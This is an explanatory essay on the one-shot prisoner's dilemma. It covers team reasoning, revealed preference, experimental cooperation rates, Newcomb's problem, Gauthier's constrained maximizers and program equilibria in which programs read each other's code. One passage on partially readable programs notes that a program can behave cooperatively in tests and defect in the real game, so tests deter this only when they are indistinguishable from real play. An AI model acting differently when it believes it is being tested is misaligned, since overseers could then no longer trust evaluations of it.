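Team reasoners and Kantians reach different conclusions when the players' roles differ. In Narahari's game, two team reasoners who knew which of them was Row might decide that Row should defect and Column should cooperate, which gives the group 6 points. A Kantian Column who counted only their own points would have no reason to accept this plan.

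Kant's test has problems outside these games. Parfit points out that nobody could rationally want everyone to practise medicine, or want nobody to. He thinks prisoner's dilemmas avoid this problem because they are the cases where people naturally ask "What if everyone did that?"

The game theorist Ken Binmore dismisses the question. In *Why all the fuss?* (2015), he recalls that his mother used to ask it when he was naughty, and that he would silently reply, "I am not everybody; I am just me." If his behaviour doesn't affect what others do, he saw no reason to care what would happen if it did. A Kantian can accept that Row's choice has no effect on Column's, and only claims that asking the question is a good way to choose. Some people argue that similar players' choices are correlated, but that is a separate argument. Two Kantians get 3 points each, but a Kantian who meets a defector gets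 nothing. Roemer accepts that people will reason like this only if they trust enough others to do the same.

### Whether such players face a dilemma at all

Binmore regards the standard analysis of the game as trivial and the attempts to refute it as fallacious. His main argument concerns what the payoffs mean. Many economists hold that a payoff is only a record of what a person would choose. Colman describes this view, the theory of revealed preference, and observes that it makes people maximise their payoffs by definition. Applied to the prisoner's dilemma, it works like this:

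1. Ask Row what they would do if they knew that Column was going to cooperate. If Row would cooperate, then Row's payoff for joint cooperation must be higher than Row's payoff for defecting alone.
2. Ask Row what they would do if they knew that Column was going to defect. If Row would cooperate again, then cooperating alone must have a higher payoff than joint defection.
3. For such a player R is greater than T and S is greater than P, so the game is not a prisoner's dilemma.

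The player with an α of 0.8 fits this description. That player faces a prisoner's dilemma when the payoffs are measured in years of prison or sums of money, but not when they're measured by what the player cares about. On this view, changing what the players want can't show that rational people cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, only that some people who seem to be in one are playing a different game.

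If payoffs are defined by what players would choose, rational players defect in every prisoner's dilemma. But this tells us very little, because we can't know that two people are in a prisoner's dilemma until we know that each would defect against both a cooperator and a defector. Anyone arguing that people need a government would first have to show that people prefer to defect in both cases, not merely that defecting earns them more.

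Defenders of team reasoning reply that payoffs may record how good each outcome is for a player without settling how she reasons. A team reasoner can agree that 5 is better for her than 3, and that she would get more by defecting, but still cooperate because she is working out what the pair should do. Parfit similarly defines the dilemma by what is better for each person, not by what each would choose, so he can describe people who cooperate and are still in it. If payoffs are like this, the claim that rational players defect needs the further premise that a rational player always asks "What should I do?", which team reasoners deny.

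The high and low game gives this reply some support. Rewriting the payoffs can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game where cooperation makes sense, but it can't explain why people choose high, because both players already prefer the outcome where both choose high.

Shafir and Tversky's experiment is also awkward for the view that choices reveal payoffs. Only 3 per cent of their subjects cooperated when they knew the other player had defected, and 16 per cent when they knew the other had cooperated, so at most 19 per cent were willing to cooperate with someone whose move they knew. Yet 37 per cent cooperated when they didn't know the other's move. At least 18 per cent therefore had prisoner's dilemma preferences, by Binmore's own test, and cooperated anyway. Binmore could say that they made a mistake, which is roughly what Shafir and Tversky thought. Or they may have been thinking as "we"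 until the experimenter told them what the other player had done, and the percentages fit both explanations.

### How often strangers cooperate

One-shot games played for money can show how often people cooperate when defecting would earn them more, but not whether those people were in a prisoner's dilemma in Binmore's sense.

Cooperation is common in such games, but the rate varies widely. Sally's meta-analysis, which also included repeated games and groups that could talk, found an average of 47 per cent and a range from 5 to 97 per cent. Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, pooled 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants to test how far payoffs explain this variation. She measured the risk of cooperating as the relative loss from cooperating with a defector, (P − S)/P, and the temptation to defect as the relative gain from exploiting a cooperator, (T − R)/T. Risk best explained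 the differences in cooperation between one-shot games, and temptation best explained those between repeated games of fixed length.

Mengel concluded in an article for LSE that worry about being exploited discourages cooperation more than greed does. Her example is a television game show in which two contestants each choose to split or steal a jackpot. A contestant whose opponent steals gets nothing whether they split or steal, so splitting carries no extra risk, and contestants split surprisingly often.

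That conclusion now looks doubtful for the prisoner's dilemma itself. In *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) re-analysed Mengel's 73 games in which people met once or kept changing partners. Only 36 had payoffs in the strict order and R above the average of T and S. Risk had no significant effect in those games, although 36 are too few to rule one out.

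Gächter and colleagues then ran their own experiments with 1,993 people. In one, 162 students and 160 online workers each played eight different games and saw no results until the end. In another, 1,609 online workers each played only one of the eight. The table shows the share of players who cooperated in four of these games, all with the same level of risk by Mengel's measure.

| T, R, P, S | Students, all eight games | Online workers, all eight games | Online workers, one game |
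|---|---|---|---|
| 600, 500, 200, 20 | 45% | 60% | 64% |
| 800, 500, 200, 20 | 38% | 40% | 53% |
| 600, 500, 400, 40 | 33% | 48% | 50% |
| 800, 500, 400, 40 | 28% | 42% | 53% |

The game with payoffs of 800, 500, 200 and 20 is the closest to the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, so between 40% and 50% of people might cooperate with the standard payoffs.

People cooperated more when joint cooperation was worth much more than joint defection. This was the only effect that appeared in every experiment. A higher temptation reduced cooperation among people who played all eight games, but had no clear effect on people who saw only one. Perhaps people notice the temptation only when they have something to compare it with. Risk had no significant effect in any experiment.

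Someone who wanted only money would defect in all eight games, and a quarter of the students did. Another 8 per cent always cooperated. The remaining two-thirds cooperated in some games and defected in others, so neither selfishness nor a fixed rule of cooperating explains what most students did.

Capraro, Jordan and Rand (2014), in *Heuristics guide the implementation of social preferences in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma experiments*, let people choose how much to cooperate. When cooperating brought a larger benefit for each unit given up, fewer people gave nothing and more gave everything. But a substantial number gave exactly half, whatever the benefit. The calculation with α can't explain this choice, because a player who values the other's points at a fixed rate should give everything or nothing.

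Khadjavi and Lange (2013), in *Prisoners and their dilemma*, had women in a German prison and female students play the game, with payoffs of 9, 7, 3 and 1. When both players chose at the same time, 55 per cent of the inmates and 37 per cent of the students cooperated, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Economists finally test prisoner's dilemma on prisoners* (2013). Lange suspected that people survive better in prison if they cooperate. Inmates were also more likely than students to meet the other participants afterwards, so the game may not have been strictly one-shot for them.

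In a second version, one player moved first and the other could see what she had done. The share of students who cooperated as first movers rose to 63 per cent, presumably because they expected their partners to cooperate in return. The inmates' rate hardly changed. Second movers in both groups behaved alike and tended to return cooperation, taking 7 points when they could have had 9, but only one inmate cooperated after seeing her partner defect.

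The second movers' choices are a good test of simple altruism. With these payoffs, cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 2 points and raises the other player's by 6, so both thresholds for α are 1/3. A player with a fixed concern for others should either always cooperate or never cooperate, whatever her partner has done. These women cared about a partner only if that partner had cooperated.

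Others have found the same pattern. *Individual Characteristics vs. Experience* describes a one-shot game in which the researchers asked people what they expected the other player to do. Fewer than 3 per cent of choices were to cooperate while expecting the other player to defect, even among people who had been generous in a separate test. In experiments by Gächter and colleagues, people also cooperated more if they thought the other player was likely to. These results fit people who dislike free riding, Sugden's team reasoners and Roemer's trusting Kantians better than they fit Parfit's altruists. As in Dawes's groups, though, people may simply assume that others will do as they do.

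The largest experiment so far, reported in *Homo cooperans (2026)*, covered 101,123 people in 125 countries. In its game, which is not quite a prisoner's dilemma, each person played with a stranger from their own country and could take $100 by defecting or $70 by cooperating. If both cooperated, the researchers donated $400 to efforts against climate change. They paid out only some of the decisions, chosen at random.

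The University of Bonn's *Most people cooperate — and underestimate others' willingness to cooperate* (2026) reports that about 69 per cent of participants across 125 countries cooperated, but that participants expected only 47 per cent of others to do so. They underestimated cooperation in 124 of the countries. In Germany, 86 per cent cooperated, but participants expected fewer than 48 per cent to do so. *Global Evidence on Cooperation* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same project, reports national cooperation rates from 28 to 92 per cent.

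Defecting always earned a participant $30 more, so it dominates for anyone who cares only about their own money. For someone who values the donation at more than $30, the game is a stag hunt. A participant who expects 47 per cent of others to cooperate should cooperate if the donation is worth more than about $64 to them, or 16 cents for each dollar given. If they knew that 69 per cent would actually cooperate, the threshold would fall to about $43.

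Accurate information can therefore increase cooperation here, as in any stag hunt. The researchers told randomly chosen participants that most people in the world consider climate change a serious problem. Those participants expected more cooperation from others and cooperated more themselves.

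## Players who think alike or can read each other

Row treats Column's move as fixed and compares 5 with 3 and 1 with 0. This assumes that the players choose independently. If Column tends to make the same choice as Row, or can see in advance what Row is disposed to do, the comparison may be the wrong one, even if both players are entirely selfish.

### Playing against a replica

In the extreme case, Column is an exact replica of Row, so the two always do the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the argument that Row should then cooperate, because only joint cooperation and joint defection are possible, and Row gets 3 from the first and 1 from the second.

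Column may not need to be an exact replica. Let q now be the probability that Column's move matches Row's, and suppose it is the same whichever move Row makes. Then:

- cooperating pays Row 3q + 0(1 − q) = 3q
- defecting pays Row 1q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q

Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when 7q is greater than 5, or when q is above about 71 per cent (5/7). For any payoffs, the threshold is (T − S)/((T − S) + (R − P)).

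The argument for cooperating works only if Row's own choice is a sign of what Column will do. Row can expect their moves to match even when it isn't. Suppose Row plans to defect and is 95 per cent sure that Column will defect whatever Row does. Row is then 95 per cent sure that their moves will match, but if Row cooperated, the chance of a match would be only 5 per cent. Row's average payoff would be 0.15 from cooperating and 1.2 from defecting, so Row should still defect.

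*Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a blog post, claims that any two fully rational players must make the same move, as replicas would, because the game is symmetric, both players know everything about it, and both make the rational move. Both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection, so the post concludes that cooperating is rational.

But rational players also choose alike if they both defect. To conclude that they cooperate, Row has to assume that whatever Row chooses is what rational players choose, as if Row could make cooperation rational by choosing it. Binmore calls this argument the fallacy of the twins in his 2007 introduction to game theory. He grants that it would be correct if Column were Row's reflection in a mirror, but then the game would have only one player and would not be a prisoner's dilemma.

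### Evidence and causes

Row's expected payoffs of 3q and 5 − 4q use the probability that Column cooperates given Row's choice. Evidential decision theory recommends the act with the highest expected payoff calculated this way, so it treats a player's own act as evidence about the rest of the world. When q is above 5/7, cooperating is strong enough evidence that the other player will cooperate that the theory recommends it.

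Causal decision theory uses the probability that Column *would* cooperate if Row did. Since Row's move has no effect on Column's, this is the probability that Column cooperates. Whatever that probability is, Row does better by defecting, just as when the players chose independently. A follower of causal decision theory would defect even if certain that a replica will make the same move, because cooperating would not make the replica cooperate.

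Philosophers often compare the two theories using Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. A player sees a thousand dollars in a transparent box, next to an opaque box that holds either a million dollars or nothing. The player can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted the player would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box, because people who do so usually find the million. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the million is already there or not, and taking both gains an extra thousand either way.

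### The prisoner's dilemma as Newcomb's problem

The philosopher David Lewis (1979) argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the two puzzles are the same. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, each of two prisoners can take a thousand dollars or leave it, and each gets a million dollars if the other leaves their thousand.

| | Column leaves the thousand | Column takes the thousand |
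|---|---|---|
| **Row leaves the thousand** | $1,000,000 each | Row $0, Column $1,001,000 |
| **Row takes the thousand** | Row $1,001,000, Column $0 | $1,000 each |

Each prisoner can take a guaranteed thousand and may also get a million, but nothing the prisoner does can affect whether the million comes. The same is true of the player in Newcomb's problem. The only difference is that the player's million depends on a prediction, while the prisoner's depends on the other prisoner's choice.

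Lewis argues that this difference doesn't matter. The prediction need not come before the choice, as long as the choice can't affect it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, if the million depends on some process that could be used to make one. One such process is to put a replica of the player in the same situation and see what it does, and a fellow prisoner is a replica, though perhaps a poor one.

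The two theories can disagree even when the replica is poor. They disagree whenever the player thinks the replica's chance of making the same choice is greater than (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. If value is proportional to money, the threshold is 50.05 per cent. Bill and Rose's exchange of caps has the same form as Lewis's game, with 3 in place of the million and 1 in place of the thousand, so its threshold is 2/3. Lewis concludes that philosophers can't dismiss Newcomb's problem as far-fetched, because prisoner's dilemmas are common.

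Lewis would take the thousand no matter how alike the prisoners were. In "Why Ain'cha Rich?", he replied to the objection that people who choose this way end up poorer.

Other philosophers doubt that the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same. Susan Hurley argued in 1991 that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is attractive because the two prisoners together can bring about joint cooperation, though neither can alone. This reason is unrelated to evidence. On this view, people who take only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem may be wrongly assuming that they share such a power with the predictor. Hurley's explanation is close to team reasoning.

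José Luis Bermúdez objects that if the prisoners are nearly certain to choose alike, they can't take seriously the two outcomes in which they choose differently. They then face only two possible outcomes, so they aren't in a prisoner's dilemma. He also argues that the predictor in Newcomb's problem isn't really a player, because it has no preferences over the outcomes. Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, defends Lewis against the first objection.

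Lewis's argument does not seem to need near-certainty that the players will choose alike. With the standard payoffs, evidential decision theory already recommends cooperating when q is 75 per cent, which leaves a one in four chance that they choose differently. All four outcomes are possible, so the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Bermúdez's objection is stronger against the argument about exact replicas. If Column can't help doing what Row does, Row can never get 5 or 0, so we can't compare Row's options while holding Column's choice fixed, as the dominance argument requires.

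### Do people cooperate with those like them?

The psychologist Ilan Fischer used the same threshold in a theory of how people behave. He proposed that people cooperate when they think the other player is similar enough to them, and that the required similarity depends on the payoffs. His experiment with 215 undergraduates varied both the payoffs and how similar the other player seemed.

| Threshold of the game | Other player seemed less similar | Other player seemed more similar |
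|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 33% cooperated | 59% cooperated |
| 0.80 | 25% cooperated | 34% cooperated |

Both changes had the effect Fischer predicted, and similarity made more difference in the game with the lower threshold. But the effect of the payoffs is weak evidence for his explanation. A lower threshold means that the gain from joint cooperation, R − P, is larger relative to T − S. Gächter and colleagues found that people cooperate more when joint cooperation is worth much more than joint defection, even if they are told nothing about similarity.

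The effect of similarity has other possible explanations. People may care more about someone who resembles them, or trust that person more. In experiments, real twins cooperate with each other more than strangers do, but the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that nobody seems to attribute this to the replica argument.

Shafir and Tversky's results would also make sense if people treated their own choices as evidence. Before Row knows Column's move, Row can take cooperating as a sign that Column will cooperate too. Once Row knows the move, Row's choice can't be evidence about it, so defecting is better. But this doesn't explain why, in the experiment on quasi-magical thinking, it mattered whether the other player had already chosen in secret. Row's choice would be equally good evidence in both cases, so some subjects seem to have acted as though they could influence the other player.

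### Dispositions that others can see

The philosopher David Gauthier made a different argument for cooperation in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He assumed that people can see, at least partly, how others are disposed to act. A constrained maximizer cooperates with people who are visibly disposed to do the same, and defects against others. A straightforward maximizer always makes the move with the highest payoff. The table shows each player's payoff when everyone's disposition is fully visible.

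| | Meets a constrained maximizer | Meets a straightforward maximizer | Meets someone who always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Constrained maximizer** | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| **Straightforward maximizer** | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| **Always cooperates** | 0 | 0 | 3 |

A constrained maximizer never does worse than a straightforward one, and does better when it meets another constrained maximizer. A selfish person who could choose between the two dispositions would therefore choose to be a constrained maximizer.

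People are not fully transparent, so they make mistakes about each other. Suppose two constrained maximizers recognise each other with probability v and otherwise both defect. Suppose also that a constrained maximizer mistakes a straightforward maximizer for one of their own with probability m, and so gets 0 while the other gets 5. If half the population is of each kind:

- constrained maximizers average 1 + v − m/2
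- straightforward maximizers average 1 + 2m

Constrained maximizers do better if v is more than 2.5 times m. If they are only a tenth of the population, v has to be more than 6.5 times m, because they rarely meet each other and often meet people who might fool them.

Straightforward maximizers therefore have a reason to look trustworthy, because each one who succeeds gets 5 instead of 1. Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, says game theorists call the idea that people can reliably read one another's intentions the Transparent Disposition Fallacy. He notes that Charles Darwin rejected the idea for much the same reasons. Binmore thinks the many reports of successful deceit in any newspaper are enough to refute it. If fakers raise m above half of v, constrained maximizers do worse no matter how many of them there are.

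The experiments on talking give mixed evidence on whether players can read each other. Students in Amsterdam had some success in predicting their partners' choices, but members of Dawes's groups had very little. Binmore also doubts that cooperation in experiments reveals a lasting disposition. He attributes the cooperation to habits learned in real life, where people meet again and can punish each other. He cites surveys of public goods experiments in which about 90 per cent of people contributed nothing once they had gained experience.

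### When the moment comes

Even if Column can read Row perfectly, Row may still have a reason to defect. Suppose Column has already cooperated after seeing that Row is a constrained maximizer. Row can now get 3 by cooperating or 5 by defecting.

The philosopher Duncan Macintosh (1991), in *Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma*, reconstructs Gauthier's case for cooperating:

1. Becoming a constrained maximizer pays, so it is rational to become one.
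2. If it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it.
3. It is therefore rational for a constrained maximizer to cooperate, even though defecting would pay more.

Macintosh objects that Gauthier's argument fails by its own standard. Being a constrained maximizer paid off for Row because it got Column to cooperate. Once Column has cooperated, being a defector pays more, so by Gauthier's standard Row should switch dispositions and defect. A well-informed Column would foresee this and not cooperate. If Row were unable to switch, both would cooperate and get 3, but Macintosh thinks Row would be acting irrationally because of a disposition that it had been rational to acquire.

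In "Assure and Threaten" (1994), Gauthier argued for a revised standard, under which it is rational to carry out a plan if doing so leaves a person better off than if they had never adopted it. Cooperating passes this test because Row gets 3 by cooperating and would have got 1 without the disposition to cooperate. Carrying out a failed threat does not pass, because the person would have done better never to have made it.

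In *Structures of interaction and theories of practical rationality* (2015), Gauthier again rejects Binmore's claim that each player should rationally defect because defecting maximizes expected utility. Gauthier and his critics disagree about which alternatives Row should compare. He compares cooperating with never having become a cooperator, while they compare the two moves Row can still make. Column has already cooperated, so Row can no longer get Column's cooperation by being trustworthy. The critics therefore think Row should ignore Gauthier's comparison, for the same reason that Lewis thinks Newcomb's player should take both boxes.

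Macintosh's own solution is that people should change what they want. A selfish player would replace their old preferences with new ones. The strongest would be to defect against anyone who will probably defect and anyone who cooperates or defects unconditionally, and the second strongest would be for joint cooperation. Two such players who know each other's preferences will cooperate, and neither will have any reason to defect when it is time to choose. The new preferences have to replace the old ones, because a person who kept both would want joint cooperation and also want to exploit the other player. By Binmore's account of payoffs, two people with these preferences aren't in a prisoner's dilemma.

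### Plans that respond to plans

If players can read each other's plans, each might make their plan depend on the other's. But if both plan "I will do what you do", the outcome is unsettled. Nigel Howard, who was probably the first to study such plans systematically, solved this problem by arranging the plans in levels.

At the lowest level, each player cooperates or defects. At the next level, Column chooses among the four plans open to Hume's second farmer. At the third level, Row chooses a move for each of Column's four plans. For example, Row might cooperate only if Column plans to imitate Row's move.

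| Column's plan | Row's move | Row gets | Column gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Defect | 5 | 0 |
| Always defect | Defect | 1 | 1 |
| Imitate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Do the opposite | Defect | 5 | 0 |

Column does best by imitating Row. Row's move is also the best reply to each of Column's plans, so joint cooperation is an equilibrium.

Row therefore needs no special commitment, but Column does, because once Row has cooperated, Column would get 5 by defecting instead of imitating. Howard's solution works only if Column must carry out the plan, as Hume's second farmer would have to if he could bind himself to return the first farmer's help. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises the questions of why a player should expect an opponent to carry out an intention that the opponent would do better to ignore, and how the players decide who will imitate and who will respond.

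The philosopher Peter Danielson avoided the question of intentions by treating players as computer programs. A program cannot reconsider, so the question becomes which program a designer should write. If each program runs the other to find out what it will do, both may run forever without making a move.

Danielson wrote two programs that avoid this when they meet copies of themselves. The first approximates a constrained maximizer, which cooperates with any program that would cooperate in return. The second, which he called a reciprocal cooperator, cooperates only if its opponent would cooperate in response to cooperation and defect in response to defection. Both get 3 against themselves and against each other, and 1 against a program that always defects. Against a program that always cooperates, the constrained maximizer gets 3 and the reciprocal cooperator gets 5.

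### Cooperating with the same text

In a program game, each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program and then makes a move. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of such programs a program equilibrium if neither player would do better by changing only their own program.

A very simple program is enough for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma: "If the other program's text is the same as mine, cooperate. Otherwise defect." According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), McAfee described it in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988, well before Tennenholtz did. If Column submits this program, Row's options are as follows:

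| Row submits | Column's program | Row gets |
|---|---|---|
| The same text | Cooperates | 3 |
| Any other program that defects | Defects | 1 |
| Any other program that cooperates | Defects | 0 |

If one player submits this program, the other does best by submitting the same text, so joint cooperation is an equilibrium. Neither player has to trust the other. A player who submits this program against one that always defects gets 1, the same as by always defecting.

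Row's choice of program affects what Column's program does, so the players' choices are no longer independent in the original sense. Evidential and causal decision theory therefore agree here. A player who follows causal decision theory can submit the program because doing so causes the other program to cooperate.

Joint defection is still an equilibrium, since neither player gains by replacing a program that always defects if the other's program also always defects. There are many other equilibria too. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for program games, similar to the one for repeated games, so programs can support the same unequal results as a contract, including the one that gives Row 4⅓ and Column 1.

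Two same-text programs also defect against each other if one player adds a space or writes the same instructions in another programming language, because the texts no longer match. The players therefore have to agree on the exact wording beforehand.

### Programs that look for proof

Researchers have designed programs that respond to what the other program does rather than how its code is written. One of them, DupocBot, searches for a proof, up to a certain length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. It therefore defects against a program that always defects and cooperates with one that always cooperates.

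The outcome is less obvious when DupocBot meets a copy of itself. Each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so each proof seems to depend on the other. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb resolves this circularity. If a system can prove that "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", then the system can prove the statement itself.

1. Take the statement "both copies cooperate".
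2. If this has a short enough proof, each copy will find it and cooperate, so the statement will be true.
3. The system can prove step 2 by examining the program's text.
4. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove that both copies cooperate.

If the limit on proof length is large enough, each copy of DupocBot finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and so cooperates. Two copies of DupocBot form a program equilibrium. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that will defect against it, so a player who submits another program can get at most 3.

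Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, used the proof-checking language Lean to verify results of this kind. They also settled the open question of what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, and turns any proof into an equally long proof about the swapped programs. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so it must be the one that defects, and it gets 5 while CupodBot gets 0.

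Proofs may be impossible to find if the other program is something like a large neural network. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses programs that run the other program instead. One of these, designed by Caspar Oesterheld, cooperates with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. If two copies meet, each may simulate the other simulating it, and so on, but eventually one of the simulated programs cooperates without running another simulation. Each program in the chain then copies that move, so both players cooperate. If ε is 1 per cent, a program that always defects averages only 1.04 against this one.

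Players can cooperate even if they choose different methods. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* shows that Oesterheld's program cooperates with programs that look for proofs. Players therefore have much less need to agree on a program's text, though both must still submit a program of a suitable kind.

### Reading only part of a program

Programs that can read each other completely are a special case, and Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that receive only partial information about each other. They prove that if each player could always replace their program with one that behaves differently but looks the same to the other player, any equilibrium without randomising would have the same outcome as one in the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that outcome is joint defection.

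If both programs cooperate, Row can switch to a program that looks the same but defects. Column's program can't detect the change, so it still cooperates, and Row gets 5 instead of 3. This makes Binmore's objection to Gauthier precise. A visible sign of trustworthiness can support cooperation only if an untrustworthy player can't also show it.

Testing a program does not always solve the problem. If Column sees only how Row's program behaves in certain tests, Row can submit one that cooperates in those tests and defects elsewhere. Duclaux and colleagues point out that tests deter this only if the program can't distinguish them from the real game.

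Partial information can still help. In their experiments, greater transparency increased the cooperation that could last in equilibrium. It also increased cooperation in simulated populations where the more successful programs became more common. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) links this to the replica argument. It starts from the idea that players should sometimes cooperate with opponents similar to them. The same-text program is an extreme example because it cooperates only with an exact copy. In a related model, each program learns just one number, a measure of how similar the two programs are. Similarity matters there because submitting a different program changes that number and so can change the other program's move.

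### Is a readable program a coordination mechanism?

In a program game version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player submits a program that can read the other's, and neither player can change their program afterwards. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), a study of language models in such games, notes that reading an opponent's code allows credible commitments that ordinary games lack. The commitment matters as much as the reading, because a player who could replace their program after the other had read it would switch to one that defects.

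In a program game, someone has to show each program the true text of the other and run both as written. Submitting a program binds the player, who can no longer choose a move at the last moment. This is much like delegating to a mediator, except that each player writes the delegate's instructions. No one has to collect fines or decide whether a player has cheated, but cooperation still depends on an arrangement that the original prisoner's dilemma does not have.

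This applies less clearly to players who are naturally readable and bound. Duclaux and colleagues count company bylaws and government constitutions as programs in this sense, along with computer code. A company with public bylaws did not necessarily adopt them to escape a prisoner's dilemma. But bylaws usually bind a company because a court will enforce them, so they rely on the kind of institution that Hobbes thought necessary.

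If people's characters were visible and fixed enough, Gauthier's constrained maximizers could cooperate in a single meeting without a court or any other addition to the game. They would be a counterexample to the claim that selfish players need an added mechanism, but not to the looser claim that something must differ from the game as defined, since one player's choice would depend on the character the other was seen to have.

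Replicas can cooperate without reading each other or binding themselves, but whether they do depends on their decision theory. Two replicas who know they are replicas cooperate and get 3 each if they follow evidential decision theory, but defect and get 1 each if they follow causal decision theory.

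## Whether rational players are at a disadvantage

The payoffs alone don't determine whether rational players, meaning those who never choose a dominated move, end up behind cooperators. Replicas who defect get 1 point each, while replicas who cooperate get 3, which suggests that rationality is a handicap. But defecting always scores more than cooperating, whatever the other player does, which suggests that cooperators must end up behind.

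### Do rational players do worse?

A pair of rational players differs from a pair of cooperators in both players' moves, and we can separate the two effects by changing one move at a time. Row gets 1 when both players defect. If only Column switches to cooperating, Row's payoff rises by 4, to 5. If Row then switches too, it falls by 2, to 3. In the other order, Row first loses 1 by cooperating alone and then gains 3 when Column also cooperates. In both orders, Row's own cooperation lowers Row's payoff, and Column's cooperation raises it by more.

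The cooperators therefore do better because they have better partners. Against any given partner the rational player earns more.

This reply comes from the debate about Newcomb's problem, in which the millionaires who took only the opaque box ask people who took both why they aren't rich if they are so clever. Lewis answered in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that people who take both boxes never had a choice about whether to have a million, because their opaque boxes were already empty. The riches "were reserved for the irrational". He preferred to call the irrational "pre-rewarded", since their choice does not cause the reward. In *Riches and Rationality*, Chloe, who took both boxes, tells the richer Erica that comparing their results is unfair because "you had more money in front of you".

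Lewis thought that the prisoner's dilemma was a version of Newcomb's problem, so his reply applies to it as well. A rational player who ends up with 1 point had a partner who defected. That player could have scored 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating, but could not have scored 3.

Lewis did not think he had won the argument. He asked whether people who take only one box must at least admit that a predictor could reward irrational choices, and decided that they need not. He imagined a predictor who leaves the million only for people he expects to make the choice that is irrational according to evidential decision theory. There can be no such predictor:

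1. Suppose taking one box is the irrational choice. Then people who take one box almost always find the million, so evidential decision theory recommends taking one box.
2. Suppose taking both boxes is the irrational choice. Then people who take both almost always find the million, so the theory recommends taking both.
3. Suppose neither choice is irrational. Then nobody ever finds a million, and taking both is better by a thousand dollars, so taking one box is irrational after all.

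Every case ends in a contradiction. Someone who follows evidential decision theory therefore can't foresee, when choosing, that the irrational choice will leave them richer. For them, expecting to end up poorer is a reason to choose differently, but for a follower of causal decision theory it is not. Lewis called this a standoff. *Richness and rationality* (2018) also argues that the argument from riches does not settle the dispute.

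The disagreement between causal and evidential decision theory arises only if a player's choice is evidence about the partner's. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, the choices are independent, so both theories recommend defecting. Followers of both can then agree that two defectors do badly because each has a partner who defects.

### When the partner responds to what a player is

Lewis's reply compares players whose partners act the same way, so it doesn't help when a partner's action depends on what sort of player they face, as it does among Gauthier's constrained maximizers. Suppose Column can often tell cooperators from defectors in advance, and cooperates with 90 per cent of the cooperators and 20 per cent of the defectors. Cooperators then average 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 points and defectors average 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8. Defectors are at a disadvantage here because of the sort of player they are,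 not because of bad luck in partners, since the same Column would probably have cooperated with a cooperator.

Defecting can be the right move even if rational players end up worse off. The blog post *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* imagines a demon who scans people's brains and tortures anyone whose rationality is above a certain level. Everyone would be better off below that level, but bad reasoning would still be bad. Similarly, once Column has decided how to treat Row, Row still gets more by defecting, though Gauthier denied that this makes defecting rational.

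This difficulty also affects people who take only one box. In *Riches and Rationality*, Chloe reminds Erica of an earlier game in which both boxes were transparent and the left one was empty if the predictor had expected the player to take both. A player who can see inside the boxes learns nothing more about their contents from her own choice, so evidential decision theory also recommends taking both. Players known to follow either causal or evidential decision theory will therefore usually find the left box empty, while those known to leave visible money behind will do better.

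Hume's second farmer has the same problem, and gets 1 point where a farmer known to be grateful would get 3.

### Do cooperators end up behind?

The dominance of defection does not tell us how often cooperators and defectors meet cooperative partners, and their average payoffs depend on that.

Suppose half of a population always cooperates and the other half always defects. If they meet at random, cooperators average 1.5 points and defectors 3. Now suppose that half of all players are certain to meet someone of their own kind, while the rest still meet at random.

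| | Partners who cooperate | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators, random meetings | 50% | 1.5 |
| Defectors, random meetings | 50% | 3 |
| Cooperators, half meet their own kind | 75% | 2.25 |
| Defectors, half meet their own kind | 25% | 2 |

In the second case, cooperators score higher on average than defectors even though defection still dominates. With the same partners, the cooperators would have averaged 4 by defecting, and the defectors would have averaged 0.75 by cooperating. The cooperators do better because they meet cooperative partners three times as often. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which one group does worse than another in every category but better overall because a larger share of its members are in the better category.

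For the general condition, let a be the share of cooperators' partners who cooperate, and b the share of defectors' partners who cooperate. Cooperators do better on average when

aR + (1 − a)S > bT + (1 − b)P

which with the standard payoffs is 3a > 1 + 4b. If meetings are random in a large population, a equals b, so cooperators always do worse.

Suppose a share r of players meet their own kind, the rest meet at random, and a share p of the population cooperates. Then a is r + (1 − r)p and b is (1 − r)p, and cooperators come out ahead when

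r > (1 + p)/(3 + p)

The share of players who meet their own kind must therefore exceed a third when cooperators are very rare, 43 per cent when they are half the population, and nearly half when almost everyone cooperates.

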